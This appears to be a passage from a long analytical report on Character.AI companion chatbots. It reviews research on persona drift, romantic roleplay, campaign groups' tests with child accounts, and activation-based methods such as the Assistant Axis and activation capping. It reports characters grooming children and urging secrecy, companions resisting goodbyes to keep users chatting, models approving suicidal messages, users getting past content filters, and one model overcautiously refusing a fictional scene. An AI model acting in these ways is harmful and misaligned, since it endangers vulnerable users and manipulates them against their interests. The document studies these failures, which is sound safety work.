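In the interviews, the personas became significantly less convincing only in the final rounds, but practical requests had weakened them by round 7, and they never recovered. The researchers also counted word combinations that distinguished the characters' answers from the models' ordinary ones, such as "Gaston" and "fights" for the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and found 41% fewer by the last round.

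At the start, models with a persona were more willing to answer dangerous questions than the same models without one. As both kinds of conversation went on, they refused more, until they refused about as often as the models without personas. Gemma 3, playing Lestat, answered a question about hurting someone at first but flatly refused it after 102 rounds of interview. Some of the new caution was excessive. Playing the witch Mary Sibley, the same model eventually refused to help stage a massacre for a television show.

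The persona's description stayed in the context throughout, since none of the conversations came near the models' context limits. It still lost influence, perhaps because the text added after it diluted its effect. Beatrix's temper may therefore fade from her replies even if Character.AI's protection for definitions keeps it in the context.

This is good evidence that long conversations don't always make a model less safe, but it is less reassuring about a chat like Setzer's. The researchers scripted the questions, so no user reacted to the characters' replies, edited them or fell in love with one. The test questions were also blunt, while Setzer's last messages were about coming home. Larger models, which stayed in persona better, showed a smaller rise in refusals.

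The effect of a fading persona also depends on the underlying model. Most of these models were general assistants that their developers had trained to refuse dangerous requests. When Setzer used Character.AI, the company was training its own models for conversation with characters. A persona that faded in one of those models might have become blander without becoming much safer.

In Liao and colleagues' tests of companions, by contrast, unsafe behaviour nearly tripled by the seventh turn in situations designed to test a companion's limits. The content of a conversation may matter more than its length. A model may return to its defaults over a hundred questions about favourite films and holidays, but move away from them after seven messages that press on a sensitive subject.

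### People who kept chatting

For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 adults in Australia, then built an imitation of Character.AI and recruited 102 adults who had used similar services. The site offered versions of 500 popular Character.AI characters, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Every character had a long-term memory, which included software that retrieved relevant stored text and added it to the context. The participants chatted for about ten minutes a day for a week, then stopped for a week.

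The researchers ran all 17,305 pairs of messages through OpenAI's moderation software and checked the ones it flagged. The share flagged for harassment fell from about 8.0% on the first day to 3.8% on the seventh, and the share flagged for violence fell from 11.6% to 8.8%. Self-harm, hate and sexual content each stayed below 0.5%, with no clear trend. Flagged content therefore didn't generally increase over a week with characters that had memory, though the participants may have tired of fight scenes.

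The flags are a crude measure of harm. One of the harassment examples is a chat in which Miles Morales, a version of Spider-Man, agrees that the rich are "fat cats". The 57 participants with the best mental health had the highest share of flagged messages, at 24.1%, compared with 6% to 11% in the three more vulnerable groups. In a rarer and more worrying example, a participant in the most distressed group asked Walter White, the drug dealer from *Breaking Bad*, whether he preferred death or prison. He chose death, in a speech that suited the character but that a suicidal person should probably not read.

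Deng and colleagues suggest that risky exchanges tend to emerge after some rapport has built up, but the timing of flagged messages is weak evidence for this. On average, the first flagged message came between 13% and 46% of the way through a day's chat, and the last between 51% and 93%. Flags scattered at random would look much the same. If a chat had three, the first would come on average a quarter of the way through and the last three quarters.

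Moods generally improved during a day's chats. Depression scores fell over the first week in the two groups that had started with the most symptoms, but the mood of the 12 participants whose main problem was anxiety declined between the first day and the sixth. Characters who acted as mentors or supportive friends improved mood in every group. In the most distressed group, romantic characters were associated with a slight fall in mood that could have been due to chance.

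One finding has been interpreted more strongly than the evidence supports. Among ten mildly distressed participants, depression scores rose again in the week without the characters. Deng and colleagues call the rise significant and report a p-value of 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend that strong about 4% of the time. But the test statistic they report, 1.05, would normally give a p-value of about 0.29, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong. The sample is also small.

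The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured whether a model would refuse a dangerous request, while Deng and colleagues tracked people's moods and the messages they exchanged with the characters. A model could become more careful about violence in the same weeks that a lonely user becomes more attached to it.

### Does memory deepen dependence?

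Families and state attorneys general have said that memory is part of what makes the characters harmful. This is plausible because a character that asks about your sister by name feels more like someone who knows you, and you lose that if you switch to another character or stop using them altogether.

The interviews in *Beyond Her* give this some support. One participant felt comforted while chatting, then felt bad on realising that they would rather talk to the character than to people, though they didn't blame memory in particular. Another, who had anxiety, found it calming that the character "goes through my history", because it brought back a time when they had felt better.

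Setzer's case shows that a strong attachment doesn't require elaborate memory tools. He sent Daenerys dozens of updates a day, and the software may soon have cut many of them from the context. But he remembered them himself and kept a journal about her. A user who remembers earlier conversations can supply much of the continuity that the character lacks.

Better memory might even have helped him by keeping his earlier talk of suicide in the context when he promised to come home, but the model might still have missed the warning.

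The evidence still lacks a comparison between people whose characters have memory and people whose characters don't. *Beyond Her* can't provide one, because every participant used characters with memory. A proper trial would have adults use the same characters on the same model, with stored memories switched on for a randomly chosen half of the adults. It would need about 400 people in each half to detect a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation. With 51 in each half, it would reliably detect only effects larger than half a standard deviation.

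Such a trial would also have to measure dependence. Failed attempts to cut down, distress when the service is unavailable and withdrawal from friends would be better signs of it than hours of use, because someone who chats for three hours a day may just enjoy it. Setzer's journal and school record suggest that he had some of these signs.

Nobody could ethically run this trial on vulnerable 14-year-olds, but Character.AI may already have data from something close to it. Robo Rhythms reports that when chat memories launched in May 2025, website users didn't get them at the same time as app users. Minors could still have open-ended chats then, so the company could compare how teenagers' usage changed on the app and on the website between the weeks before the launch and the weeks after. The two groups probably differed in other ways, so the result wouldn't be conclusive, but it would be better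 evidence than anyone has published about the age group at the centre of the lawsuits.

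## Romantic roleplay: what users ask for and what the platform supplies

Setzer's attachment to Daenerys was romantic. A romance on Character.AI can start because the user asks for one, because the creator wrote a character who is already in love when the chat opens, or because the model turns an ordinary conversation romantic without anyone asking. The company can encourage all three through how it designs the product and which characters it shows people.

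### What creators write

For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues collected the text creators had written for 5.76 million characters. They analysed 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters and 1,000 random ones. The median popular character had about 29 million interactions with users, and the median random one had about 800.

| What the creator's text set up | Popular characters | Random characters |
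|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| An imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| An unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

The researchers used "intimate" broadly, to cover anything from a husband to a flirtatious stranger, but romance is still one of the main things people make characters for. Mafia Boss Fling had about 134 million interactions. Possessive lovers are also common, so the Daenerys character's request that Setzer stay faithful would have suited many of the site's most popular characters.

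Popularity is imperfect evidence of demand, because people can only choose from the characters they come across. The study also covers what creators wrote, not chats, so it can't show whether a character described as jealous reliably acts that way.

In Kieserman and colleagues' table, only 23% of the popular characters had a stated age, and 21% of those included someone aged 13 to 17. That is about 5% of all the popular characters, or roughly 70, so the paper's claim that an "overwhelming majority" of characters were explicitly underage is too strong.

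Many creators seem to write very little about their characters. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) studied 2.1 million greetings. Only 4% of the characters in its sample had a definition, and 33% had a long description. Some creators may have hidden their definitions, so the share with definitions could be higher. But if most characters have little more than a name and an opening scene, the model has to supply the rest of a romantic roleplay.

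A character's greeting can establish much of the roleplay before the user types anything. Lee and Joseph found greetings about arranged marriages and toxic relationships, and the greetings often gave the user less power than the other people in the scene.

Users who seek a romance can also get behavior they didn't ask for. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a woman who began a relationship with a user-made companion based on a character from a book she hadn't read. He seemed like a gentleman at first, but he later told her that she looked like an idiot and objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party.

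### Too little romance, and too much

Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 posts from Reddit communities about Character.AI. Users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much. One wrote that the filter had started blocking even cuddling and kissing. Others traded advice on getting past it and congratulated people who succeeded. A user told Carolina News & Reporter, a student news service, that she had spent a lot of time trying to get past the filter and found it "surprisingly easy".

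The company's argument that users steer the story fits these people well. They wanted sexual replies and worked to get them.

A smaller group of users hadn't wanted romance, or hadn't wanted it so soon. One complained that a character had proposed marriage after a single compliment. Others disliked flirting in stories about families, and one posted a scene of sexual coercion with a warning to other readers. *Technically Love* (2026), a wider study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found the same two complaints: some people were angry that an update had removed romance, while others reported sexual advances they hadn't invited. About a fifth of the posts concerned risky or unwanted behaviour by the AI.

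These complaints are compatible. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction and roleplay may drift towards romance, while a separate filter blocks replies that go too far, so the same user could get unwanted flirting in one chat and have a kiss blocked in another.

Unwanted advances also occur on Replika, where each user sets up a single companion instead of talking to characters written by strangers. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) reports that 177 Replika users, 22.1% of those whose accounts the researchers studied, complained of sexual behaviour that continued after they had objected. Another creator's text can't explain those advances. Replika runs different models, so this is only indirect evidence that creators aren't always the cause of unwanted advances on Character.AI.

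Reddit posts can't show how often any of this happens, since people rarely post about uneventful chats. In the posts, users disagree about whom to blame. When one user complained about an aggressive character, another asked what the user had done to make it act like that. Others blamed creators who didn't know how to use the tools. Some creators put a disclaimer in the greeting saying they couldn't fully control the character.

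### What the company adds

A romance is more convincing if the character claims to be a person. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), by a non-profit that reviews media for families, reports that characters often said they weren't human. But it also reports that on every test account, some characters claimed to be real, to have feelings or to have had human experiences.

A character's claim to be human is sometimes just part of the fiction. Daenerys is human in *Game of Thrones*, so a character playing her has to talk like one. The claim becomes deceptive when a user steps out of the story and sincerely asks whether a real person is there. A notice below each chat said that the character wasn't a real person, but Common Sense Media's testers stopped noticing it.

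The company's marketing encouraged frequent use. Common Sense Media quotes the slogan "Personalized AI for every moment of your day", which suggests constant company but doesn't mention romance.

The company also chose characters to display. In a statement about a data leak in December 2024, it said the mistake happened while it was refreshing "the list of featured Characters on our homepage". It also published a much larger index of about 840,000 characters, which Kieserman and colleagues describe as curated by the company. Characters they collected from that index had a median of about 20,000 interactions, compared with 469 for the others. The company may have listed characters that were already popular, or the listing may have helped make them popular.

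None of these studies reports what share of the featured characters were romantic. A researcher with old copies of the home page could work out that share and compare it with the 51% found among random characters. A figure of 80%, for example, would mean the company was promoting romance well beyond what creators were writing, while 30% would mean it was playing romance down.

### The test with child accounts

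In September 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a test of how characters treated children. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* reports that adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15, opened an account for each and chose ten characters per child. Each character had to suit the child's interests and have at least 5,000 previous interactions. The 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, then the minimum, but the researchers told each character that she was 12.

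The researchers talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five. They dropped the 24 characters whose replies were perfunctory or repetitive and had longer conversations with the other 26. In about 50 hours, they counted 669 harmful replies.

| Type of harm | Replies | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
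| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 | 15% |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

Each reply counted once, no matter how many harmful sentences it contained. The definitions were broad. Grooming included excessive praise and a character picking the child up, as well as simulated sexual activity. Emotional manipulation included "mimicking human connection", which a friendly character can hardly avoid, as well as encouraging a child to lie to their parents. ParentsTogether Action doesn't report how many replies the researchers received in total, so the 669 can't be converted to a percentage and compared with the 35.7% of replies that other researchers judged harmful when simulated users chatted with two romantic characters.

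The worst examples would still count under narrower definitions. All the grooming conversations involved adult characters, and several of these characters told the child to hide the relationship from their parents. When a child said she was much younger than one character, he replied that age was "just a number".

ParentsTogether Action says that sometimes researchers raised sensitive topics and sometimes characters did, but it doesn't count how often each happened. Its published examples include both. A character called Art Teacher confessed romantic feelings to the 12-year-old after she said she admired him. In a chat with Sea Artist, the tester proposed taking the relationship further after the two had been flirting, and the character agreed. The groups published full transcripts, so anyone could count how often each side raised romance first.

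That count would matter a great deal if the users were adults, because an adult who asks for a love scene and gets one has little to complain about. But when a user says she is 12, an adult character should refuse to take part, no matter who starts the scene, just as a human adult should.

The filter stopped some of the most explicit replies, but in the chats with Art Teacher and Sea Artist, it blocked a message only after the romance had been building for some time. Sea Artist then urged the child to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. ParentsTogether Action compares this to a predator moving a child to a less closely watched service, and asks whether the training text included conversations like that. It might have, but people in ordinary online roleplay also move to private messages, and a model could have learned the phrase from them. In another chat, the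 character asked a tester's age, and the filter stopped her from typing that she was 13. The rule was presumably meant to protect children, but it kept the model from receiving her age, which it needed.

The notifications that arrived after a child left are better evidence of the company's own part. When the testers took breaks, many characters messaged them to ask them to come back. An adult stepsister character, for example, "was growing impatient". A model may have written those words, but the company built the system that sent them to a child's phone, and neither the creator nor the child had to do anything to trigger it.

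### How far to trust the test

The testers were adults who knew what they were looking for and worked for groups that campaign on children's safety. They wrote one of the invented children as curious about romance and another as ready for a girlfriend. Some of the characters they chose were plainly romantic, including Prince Ben (your boyfriend) and Enticed Stepsister. They dropped the dull characters, which left the ones most likely to develop a scene. ParentsTogether Action doesn't say whether two people working separately would have marked the same replies as harmful.

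The test shows that such chats were available on accounts registered to minors, even when the user had stated a child's age in the chat. The test can't measure how often real teenagers had them.

Character.AI had already given a general answer to this kind of criticism in December 2024, when it said that bad replies often came from users prompting a character "to try to elicit that kind of response", according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. This applies to some of the testers' messages, but it is less persuasive about Art Teacher's confession and doesn't apply to a notification.

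Common Sense Media had tested the service a few months earlier, in an assessment last updated in April 2025. It worked with psychiatrists at a Stanford laboratory and concluded that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI. Its testers also did much of the prompting. One asked a character to play "a mean teacher", and others used a long message that demanded brutal honesty and swearing. The assessment gives examples without counting them, so it is even less useful than the ParentsTogether test for estimating how common the problem was.

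It also states as fact that a companion "initiated" the sexual exchanges with Setzer. That is his mother's allegation, and the New York Times Magazine's account of the chats was more mixed.

In the assessment, the service usually refused explicit roleplay in text on teen accounts. When testers switched to voice, some found that the limits seemed to disappear and characters would take part in almost any kind of sexual roleplay. Switching to voice doesn't change what the character's creator wrote, so the difference probably came from the company's own system, perhaps because a filter that covered typed chats didn't cover spoken ones.

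The two assessments' findings on text are more consistent than they first appear. ParentsTogether Action found a lot of grooming in written chats, and Common Sense Media says that every character it tested would describe kissing and suggestive behaviour, in text as well as voice. Both found that a filter blocked the most explicit material but let a romance between an adult character and a child continue up to that point.

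### When good acting is the problem

Suppose marrowfan writes another character, a lonely lighthouse keeper called Edmund who adores the user, and gives him no cruel instructions. The table compares Edmund's likely replies with what a sensible friend or counsellor would do.

| The user writes | Edmund, played well | A friend or counsellor |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to a party on Saturday." | "Who will be there? I hate to share you." | Hopes the user has fun |
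| "I have to go to bed." | "So soon? It's dark here without you." | Says good night |
| "I don't want to live any more." | "Then live for me." | Drops the story and helps the user reach someone who can keep them safe |

Sam, who is in her forties and has plenty of friends, might enjoy the first two replies. They would be worse for a teenager who has stopped seeing anyone else. The third is dangerous for anybody, although it could be a moving line in a novel. The model's output is consistent with Edmund's character in all three.

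Developers have reasons to reward that faithfulness. Lee and Joseph note that researchers who evaluate roleplay models look for models that stay in character and lead the conversation. A model that interrupts a love scene to recommend a hotline could score lower on such a test. If a developer trained a model to score well and measured nothing else, the training might remove the interruptions that vulnerable users need.

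AI companions resist goodbyes often enough that researchers have classified the ways they do it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a GPT model to chat with companions on six apps, including popular Character.AI characters, and then say goodbye. It collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some companions implied that leaving would hurt them, and others carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. A lovesick character would naturally do either, but both also keep people chatting, which benefits the company whether or not anyone planned it.

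Common Sense Media found a similar problem in a conversation about abuse. A tester said her father had hurt her and locked her in her room, then asked what the character would do to him. It threatened "extreme measures", which the group compares to the response of a friend or intimate partner. A child in that position would need an adult who could get her out of the house, not the kind of threat a loyal boyfriend makes in an action film.

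The role makes such failures more likely but not unavoidable. Edmund could stay devoted while telling the user to enjoy the party and come back with stories. A human actor who saw that someone in the audience was really hurt would stop the play. The company can do something similar by showing a message outside the story, as its hotline pop-ups do, or by having the model drop the role. A creator could write a kinder Edmund, but only the company can make sure that every romantic character on the service can step out of the story.

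### What the company changed for minors

In December 2024 Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers. CBS News quotes the company as saying it placed "more conservative limits" on replies, "particularly when it comes to romantic content". Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company had developed the model within the previous month. So the company could fairly quickly develop a model intended to make characters less romantic for one group of users.

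The ParentsTogether test suggests that the change wasn't enough. Its accounts were registered to minors, so the teen model presumably wrote the replies.

The company also stopped minors from editing characters' replies. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes this as a way to stop them from getting around the limits on suggestive content. The restriction partly supports the company's account of Setzer's chats, because it suggests that users did edit replies to make conversations more explicit. It also shows that the company could remove the editing feature. If the restriction was working in 2025, a child's edits can't have produced any of the harmful replies in the ParentsTogether test.

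The largest change came in October 2025, when the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company limited minors to two hours a day in the meantime and promised a new system for checking ages. ParentsTogether Action had called for an adults-only service the month before, but the company cited questions from regulators, and the timing alone doesn't show that the group's test influenced the decision. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but worried about teenagers who would suddenly lose a character they depended on. She also pointed out that the features that encourage dependence remained in place for adults.

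Kieserman and colleagues warn that stricter limits may also lead people who want romantic roleplay to move to services with fewer rules. They suggest letting users hide characters written for intimacy, which would help users who don't want romance without restricting those who do.

These changes are good evidence that the company controlled what it changed, but they don't necessarily show that it was at fault. Fault also depends on what the company could have done at the time of the harm and what it knew or should have known then. A model that took a month to develop in late 2024 might have been much harder to build in 2023. A company may also make a change because it has learned something new, or because it is being sued and wants to be cautious. U.S. federal courts make a similar distinction under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A plaintiff generally can't use a later safety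 measure to prove negligence or a defect, but can use it to show control or feasibility if the defendant disputes them. Without this limit, companies would have a reason not to fix dangerous products.

The feasibility point is weaker for the ban than for the teen model. Refusing accounts to people who say they are under 18 requires no advance in AI, so Character.AI could have done it when it opened in 2022. Some teenagers would have lied about their age, as the tester playing a 12-year-old did. But Setzer didn't need to lie, because he was 14 when he joined and the service was open to 13-year-olds. Whether the company was wrong to let him in depends on what it had reason to expect when it set the age limit.

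## Where a disposition to harm resides

When Character.AI changed its model for teenagers, it was trying to change how its characters tended to reply, including in chats not yet started. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition. A disposition can exist for years without affecting behavior, which makes it hard to tell whether it belongs to the model, the character or only one chat, and therefore what someone would have to change to remove it.

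### Fragile glass, packing and keys

The usual example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. A glass may sit in a cupboard for fifty years without breaking and still be fragile all that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives a simple definition that many philosophers have used. An object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it if those conditions came about. A fragile glass, for example, would break if someone struck it.

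The definition runs into trouble when something interferes. If someone wraps the glass in packing material and then strikes it, it survives, though most people would still call it fragile. The packing *masks* the disposition by preventing the breaking without changing the glass. Other interference removes the disposition itself, as when a device senses that someone is about to touch a live wire and cuts the power just in time. An object can also appear to have a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it will break whenever someone strikes it if a man who hates the sound of styrofoam responds by tearing it apart.

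All of these have counterparts on Character.AI. A filter on replies masks the model's tendency, since the model still writes the harmful reply but the filter keeps it from the user. When testers found that the limits on teen accounts seemed to disappear in voice chats, the tendency may have been unmasked, like the glass without its packing. If the service switched to a safer model whenever a user mentioned suicide, the switch would work like the device on the wire. An edited message is like the styrofoam dish. Sam could rewrite one of Beatrix Loam's replies as an insult, and it would appear under Beatrix's name even if neither the model nor the definition tended to produce insults.

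According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Choi and Gundersen deny that the packed glass is still fragile. They argue that it has only a disposition to break when struck *without the packing*. Character.AI could similarly argue that its service, filters included, has little tendency to harm anyone, even if the model alone has such a tendency. That would be a fair defence if the filters worked, because users only ever interact with the filtered model. But the company's engineers still have to know how prone the unfiltered model is to cause harm to decide how much filtering it needs.

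Philosophers also disagree about whether a disposition depends only on the object that has it. David Lewis thought that it did, so a perfect copy of a fragile glass would have to be fragile too. Jennifer McKitrick has argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, or partly dependent on the surroundings. For example, a key loses the power to open a certain door if someone changes the lock, even though the key stays the same. Defenders of Lewis's view can reply that the key keeps a different power, to open any lock of the right shape.

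### The weights, the character and the chat

A model's weights are a file of numbers. A perfect copy on another company's computers would give the same probabilities for the same text, so the weights have their dispositions, in Lewis's sense, regardless of their surroundings. But those dispositions cover every text anyone might enter, and the same weights may tend to produce cruelty after one text and gardening advice after another.

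A character's definition is more like the key. Suppose marrowfan tells Beatrix to convince visitors that they are worthless. The instruction has the power to produce insults on a model that follows it, but very little power on a model that doesn't. The company can remove that power by changing the model, without editing the definition. In his 1997 paper *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis describes dispositions that come in pairs, where two things produce a response together. For example, salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and water is disposed to dissolve it. A cruel definition and a compliant model seem to be paired in the same way.

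A single chat can have a tendency that the character lacks elsewhere. After a long evening of tender messages, Beatrix may be very likely to call Sam "love", while in other users' chats she still complains about their seedlings. If Sam starts a new chat, that tendency is gone, unless a retained memory brings some of it back.

Let *W* be the model's weights, *D* the character's text, *H* the chat so far, including the user persona, and *p*(*W*, *D*, *H*) the probability that the next reply is harmful. The disposition of the weights is the whole pattern of values that *p* takes as *D* and *H* vary. The disposition of a character is the pattern when *D* is also fixed and only *H* varies. At one moment in one chat, all three are fixed, so *p* is a single number. The table illustrates this with invented figures for Edmund, the adoring lighthouse keeper.

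| What has the tendency | What is fixed | Chance of a harmful reply | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | *W* | 0.1%, averaged over all chats on the service | Changing the model |
| The model with Edmund's text | *W* and *D* | 2%, averaged over Edmund's chats | Changing the model or rewriting Edmund |
| One long chat with Edmund | *W*, *D* and *H* | 30% for the next reply | Either of those, or starting a new chat |

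The 0.1% depends on the characters people write as well as on the model's weights, so it would rise if more people wrote characters like Edmund. It is still the figure the company should worry about most. At 30,000 messages a second, a rate the service has exceeded, that would be 30 harmful replies a second, and no creator or user would be able to notice.

The same distinctions apply to the Daenerys character's request that Setzer stay faithful. If the company reran her definition in many new chats and the request never appeared, the tendency probably existed only in that one conversation. If it appeared often, the definition or the weights would be a better explanation.

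### Role-play all the way down

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out to describe what chatbots do without treating them as people, and its account seems to favour the company. It argues that the model plays whatever part the text sets out for it. As the chat goes on, new text adds to or overrides the original description, and the part changes. A user can therefore coax a chatbot into a role its designers never intended, "deliberately or unwittingly". The model learns these parts from its training text, which is full of love triangles, so it can easily play the rejected lover.

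They compare the model to an improviser who hasn't settled on a part, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and a person tries to guess it. When the person gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, because it had never chosen one. Similarly, if Setzer had regenerated the request for loyalty, the next Daenerys might have been gracious about other women and fitted the chat equally well. On this account, the replies did not come from a settled Daenerys who had been jealous all along.

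The company could make good use of this. Shanahan and colleagues think the underlying model has no authentic voice or agenda, so they reject the common idea that a chatbot's vicious output shows what it is really like. A model can write a possessive lover's lines without being possessive, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without being murderous. On this view, nobody has to suppose that Character.AI built a machine that wanted to separate a boy from his friends, because the lines belonged to a character that its creator and the user had mostly defined.

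I find this persuasive as an account of motive, but it doesn't show that the model contributed nothing.

A readiness to play any part is a disposition. An actor who would keep playing the lover after learning that his scene partner was a real 12-year-old has a trait that most actors lack, whatever he feels. Two models could both lack desires and still differ in whether they stop the romance when a user says he is 14. The ten models that played the same companions did not need hidden goals to behave unsafely, and they differed enormously in how often they did so.

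Shanahan and colleagues concede that vicious replies show that a model can support vicious characters, and they warn that role-played acts can do real harm. They point out that someone who has sent real money to a fraudulent chatbot would get little comfort from hearing that it was only playing a role. The word "unwittingly" is also a problem for the company, since a user who doesn't realise he is changing the role can hardly be steering it.

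Their account is mainly about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training in how to behave. They say it is unclear how well the account fits models with that training. Character.AI said it was putting data from users' chats back into its models, so the account may fit the model behind Daenerys less well.

### Persona capture and what researchers can measure

"Persona capture" means that a model follows a persona at the expense of its safe defaults. The term doesn't seem to have an established source. *Persona Capture*, a page on what looks like a personal project site, defines it in much the same way, while the researchers discussed below write about "persona drift". It is best treated as a working term, and a slightly misleading one, because "capture" implies that something from outside has taken over the model, while research on models' internals suggests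 that the persona was already in the model.

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the direction that corresponds to a trait, they commonly have the model write some replies that show the trait and some that don't, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. They can then measure how far a new reply's activations lie along that direction. They can also add the direction to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

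In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found such directions for traits including evil, sycophancy (flattering agreement) and a tendency to make things up. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, summarises the results. Pushing a model along one of these directions produced the trait, and written instructions, examples in the chat and further training could all move a model along the same directions.

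If that last result also holds for Character.AI's model, a creator's definition and the company's training both act on the same internal quantity. Measuring that quantity wouldn't show how much each contributed. To find out, you would have to remove the effect of one and measure again.

### Drifting away from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates its default persona, the helpful assistant, from the other characters it can play. They studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered 240 questions under each of five sets of instructions, giving 1,200 replies per role. The researchers kept the replies in which the model played the role well enough, averaged their activations and subtracted that average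 from the average for the model's ordinary replies. They called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

In all three models it lined up closely with the main way the roles differed. Gemma had nearly the same pattern of roles before it was trained as an assistant. That training seems to have settled the model in one part of an existing space of roles without removing the rest.

The researchers then gave the models 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it, such as an extremist. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these. Without the personas, the rate was between 0.5% and 4.5%. The personas came from a collection meant to defeat safety training, so the high rates don't show how a typical Character.AI character would behave. But they suggest that safety training had masked the models' disposition to give harmful answers without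 removing it.

A persona's distance from the assistant only partly predicted how harmful it was. In a separate test, the two had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. This supports part of the company's case, because it means what a creator writes still matters a good deal once the model has left its default.

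A model can also drift from its default assistant persona when no creator has given it a character. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, this time giving the model under test no role. It stayed close to the assistant persona when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted well away when the user talked about emotional troubles, as if to a therapist, or pressed it about its own awareness.

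The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So earlier drift did not strongly carry over into later replies, and a practical question could bring the model back. This may partly explain why the personas that Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned faded over long runs of ordinary requests. A distressed user is less likely to ask practical questions, and each new confession may keep the model where it is.

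Two of the researchers' case studies resemble Setzer's chats. In one, a simulated user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, and Qwen offered to always listen. When the user resolved never to talk to anyone else, Qwen promised to be with them forever and missed what may have been a hint of suicide. In the other, the user grew attached to Llama, which was cautious at first but later told them, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". When the user wrote about wanting to leave the world behind, Llama approved. In both chats, the model's replies moved slowly away from the assistant end of the axis.

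No one had written a persona like Daenerys for these models. The devoted companion came from the models' weights and the user's messages, so models can produce replies like these without a creator's text. The researchers chose the cases as illustrations, though, and don't report how often such chats go wrong.

### Limiting the drift

To hold a model near its default, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for its position on the axis. They call this activation capping, and the rule is short:

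*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far *h* lies along it, and *τ* is the minimum. Suppose *v* has length one and *τ* is 5. If ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is 7, the rule changes nothing, but if it is 2, the rule adds 3*v* to *h* to raise it to 5. The researchers applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with a minimum close to the assistant's typical position.

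Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the two companion chats with capping, both models' replies gently encouraged the user to seek out other people, and Llama's treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. The replays used the user's original messages, so they can't show how a person would have responded to the better replies.

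None of the four tests measured how well a model plays a character, which is the service Character.AI sells. A cap that kept every character close to the assistant might make Daenerys sound out of character. In one more encouraging example, Qwen was told to play a broker who dealt in inside information. With capping, it still took the role but refused the illegal requests or suggested lawful alternatives. A company that runs romantic characters would similarly want a lover who stays in the story but won't encourage a child to give up her friends. Researchers would have to test that on many more characters. The method also dates from January 2026, almost two years after Setzer died, so it isn't evidence of what the company could have done for him.

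None of these studies examined Character.AI's model. Gemma, Qwen and Llama are general assistants, trained to have a default assistant persona that they can drift away from. A model trained to play characters may have a weaker default or none, in which case Daenerys would have been far from the assistant persona from her first message. Testing this would require access to the model's weights.

### Selecting a persona

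Marks and colleagues combine many of these findings in what they call the persona selection model. To predict text well, a language model has to learn how people and characters of many kinds behave. Later training makes one of these characters, the assistant, much more probable, and the text of a chat shifts the probabilities again.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead to persona capture. Suppose that when a chat with Edmund begins, the odds are 99 to 1 that he is easygoing and not possessive. By chance, the model writes a jealous line, which is four times as likely from a possessive Edmund as from an easygoing one. The odds are now 99 to 4. After three such lines they are 99 to 64, and the probability that he is possessive has risen from 1% to about 39%. Nobody asked for a possessive Edmund, but the model's own earlier lines became evidence about who was speaking.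 A real model may follow this logic only roughly.

The same reasoning applies to training. Other researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code when nobody had asked for it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This broader change didn't occur when the training examples asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

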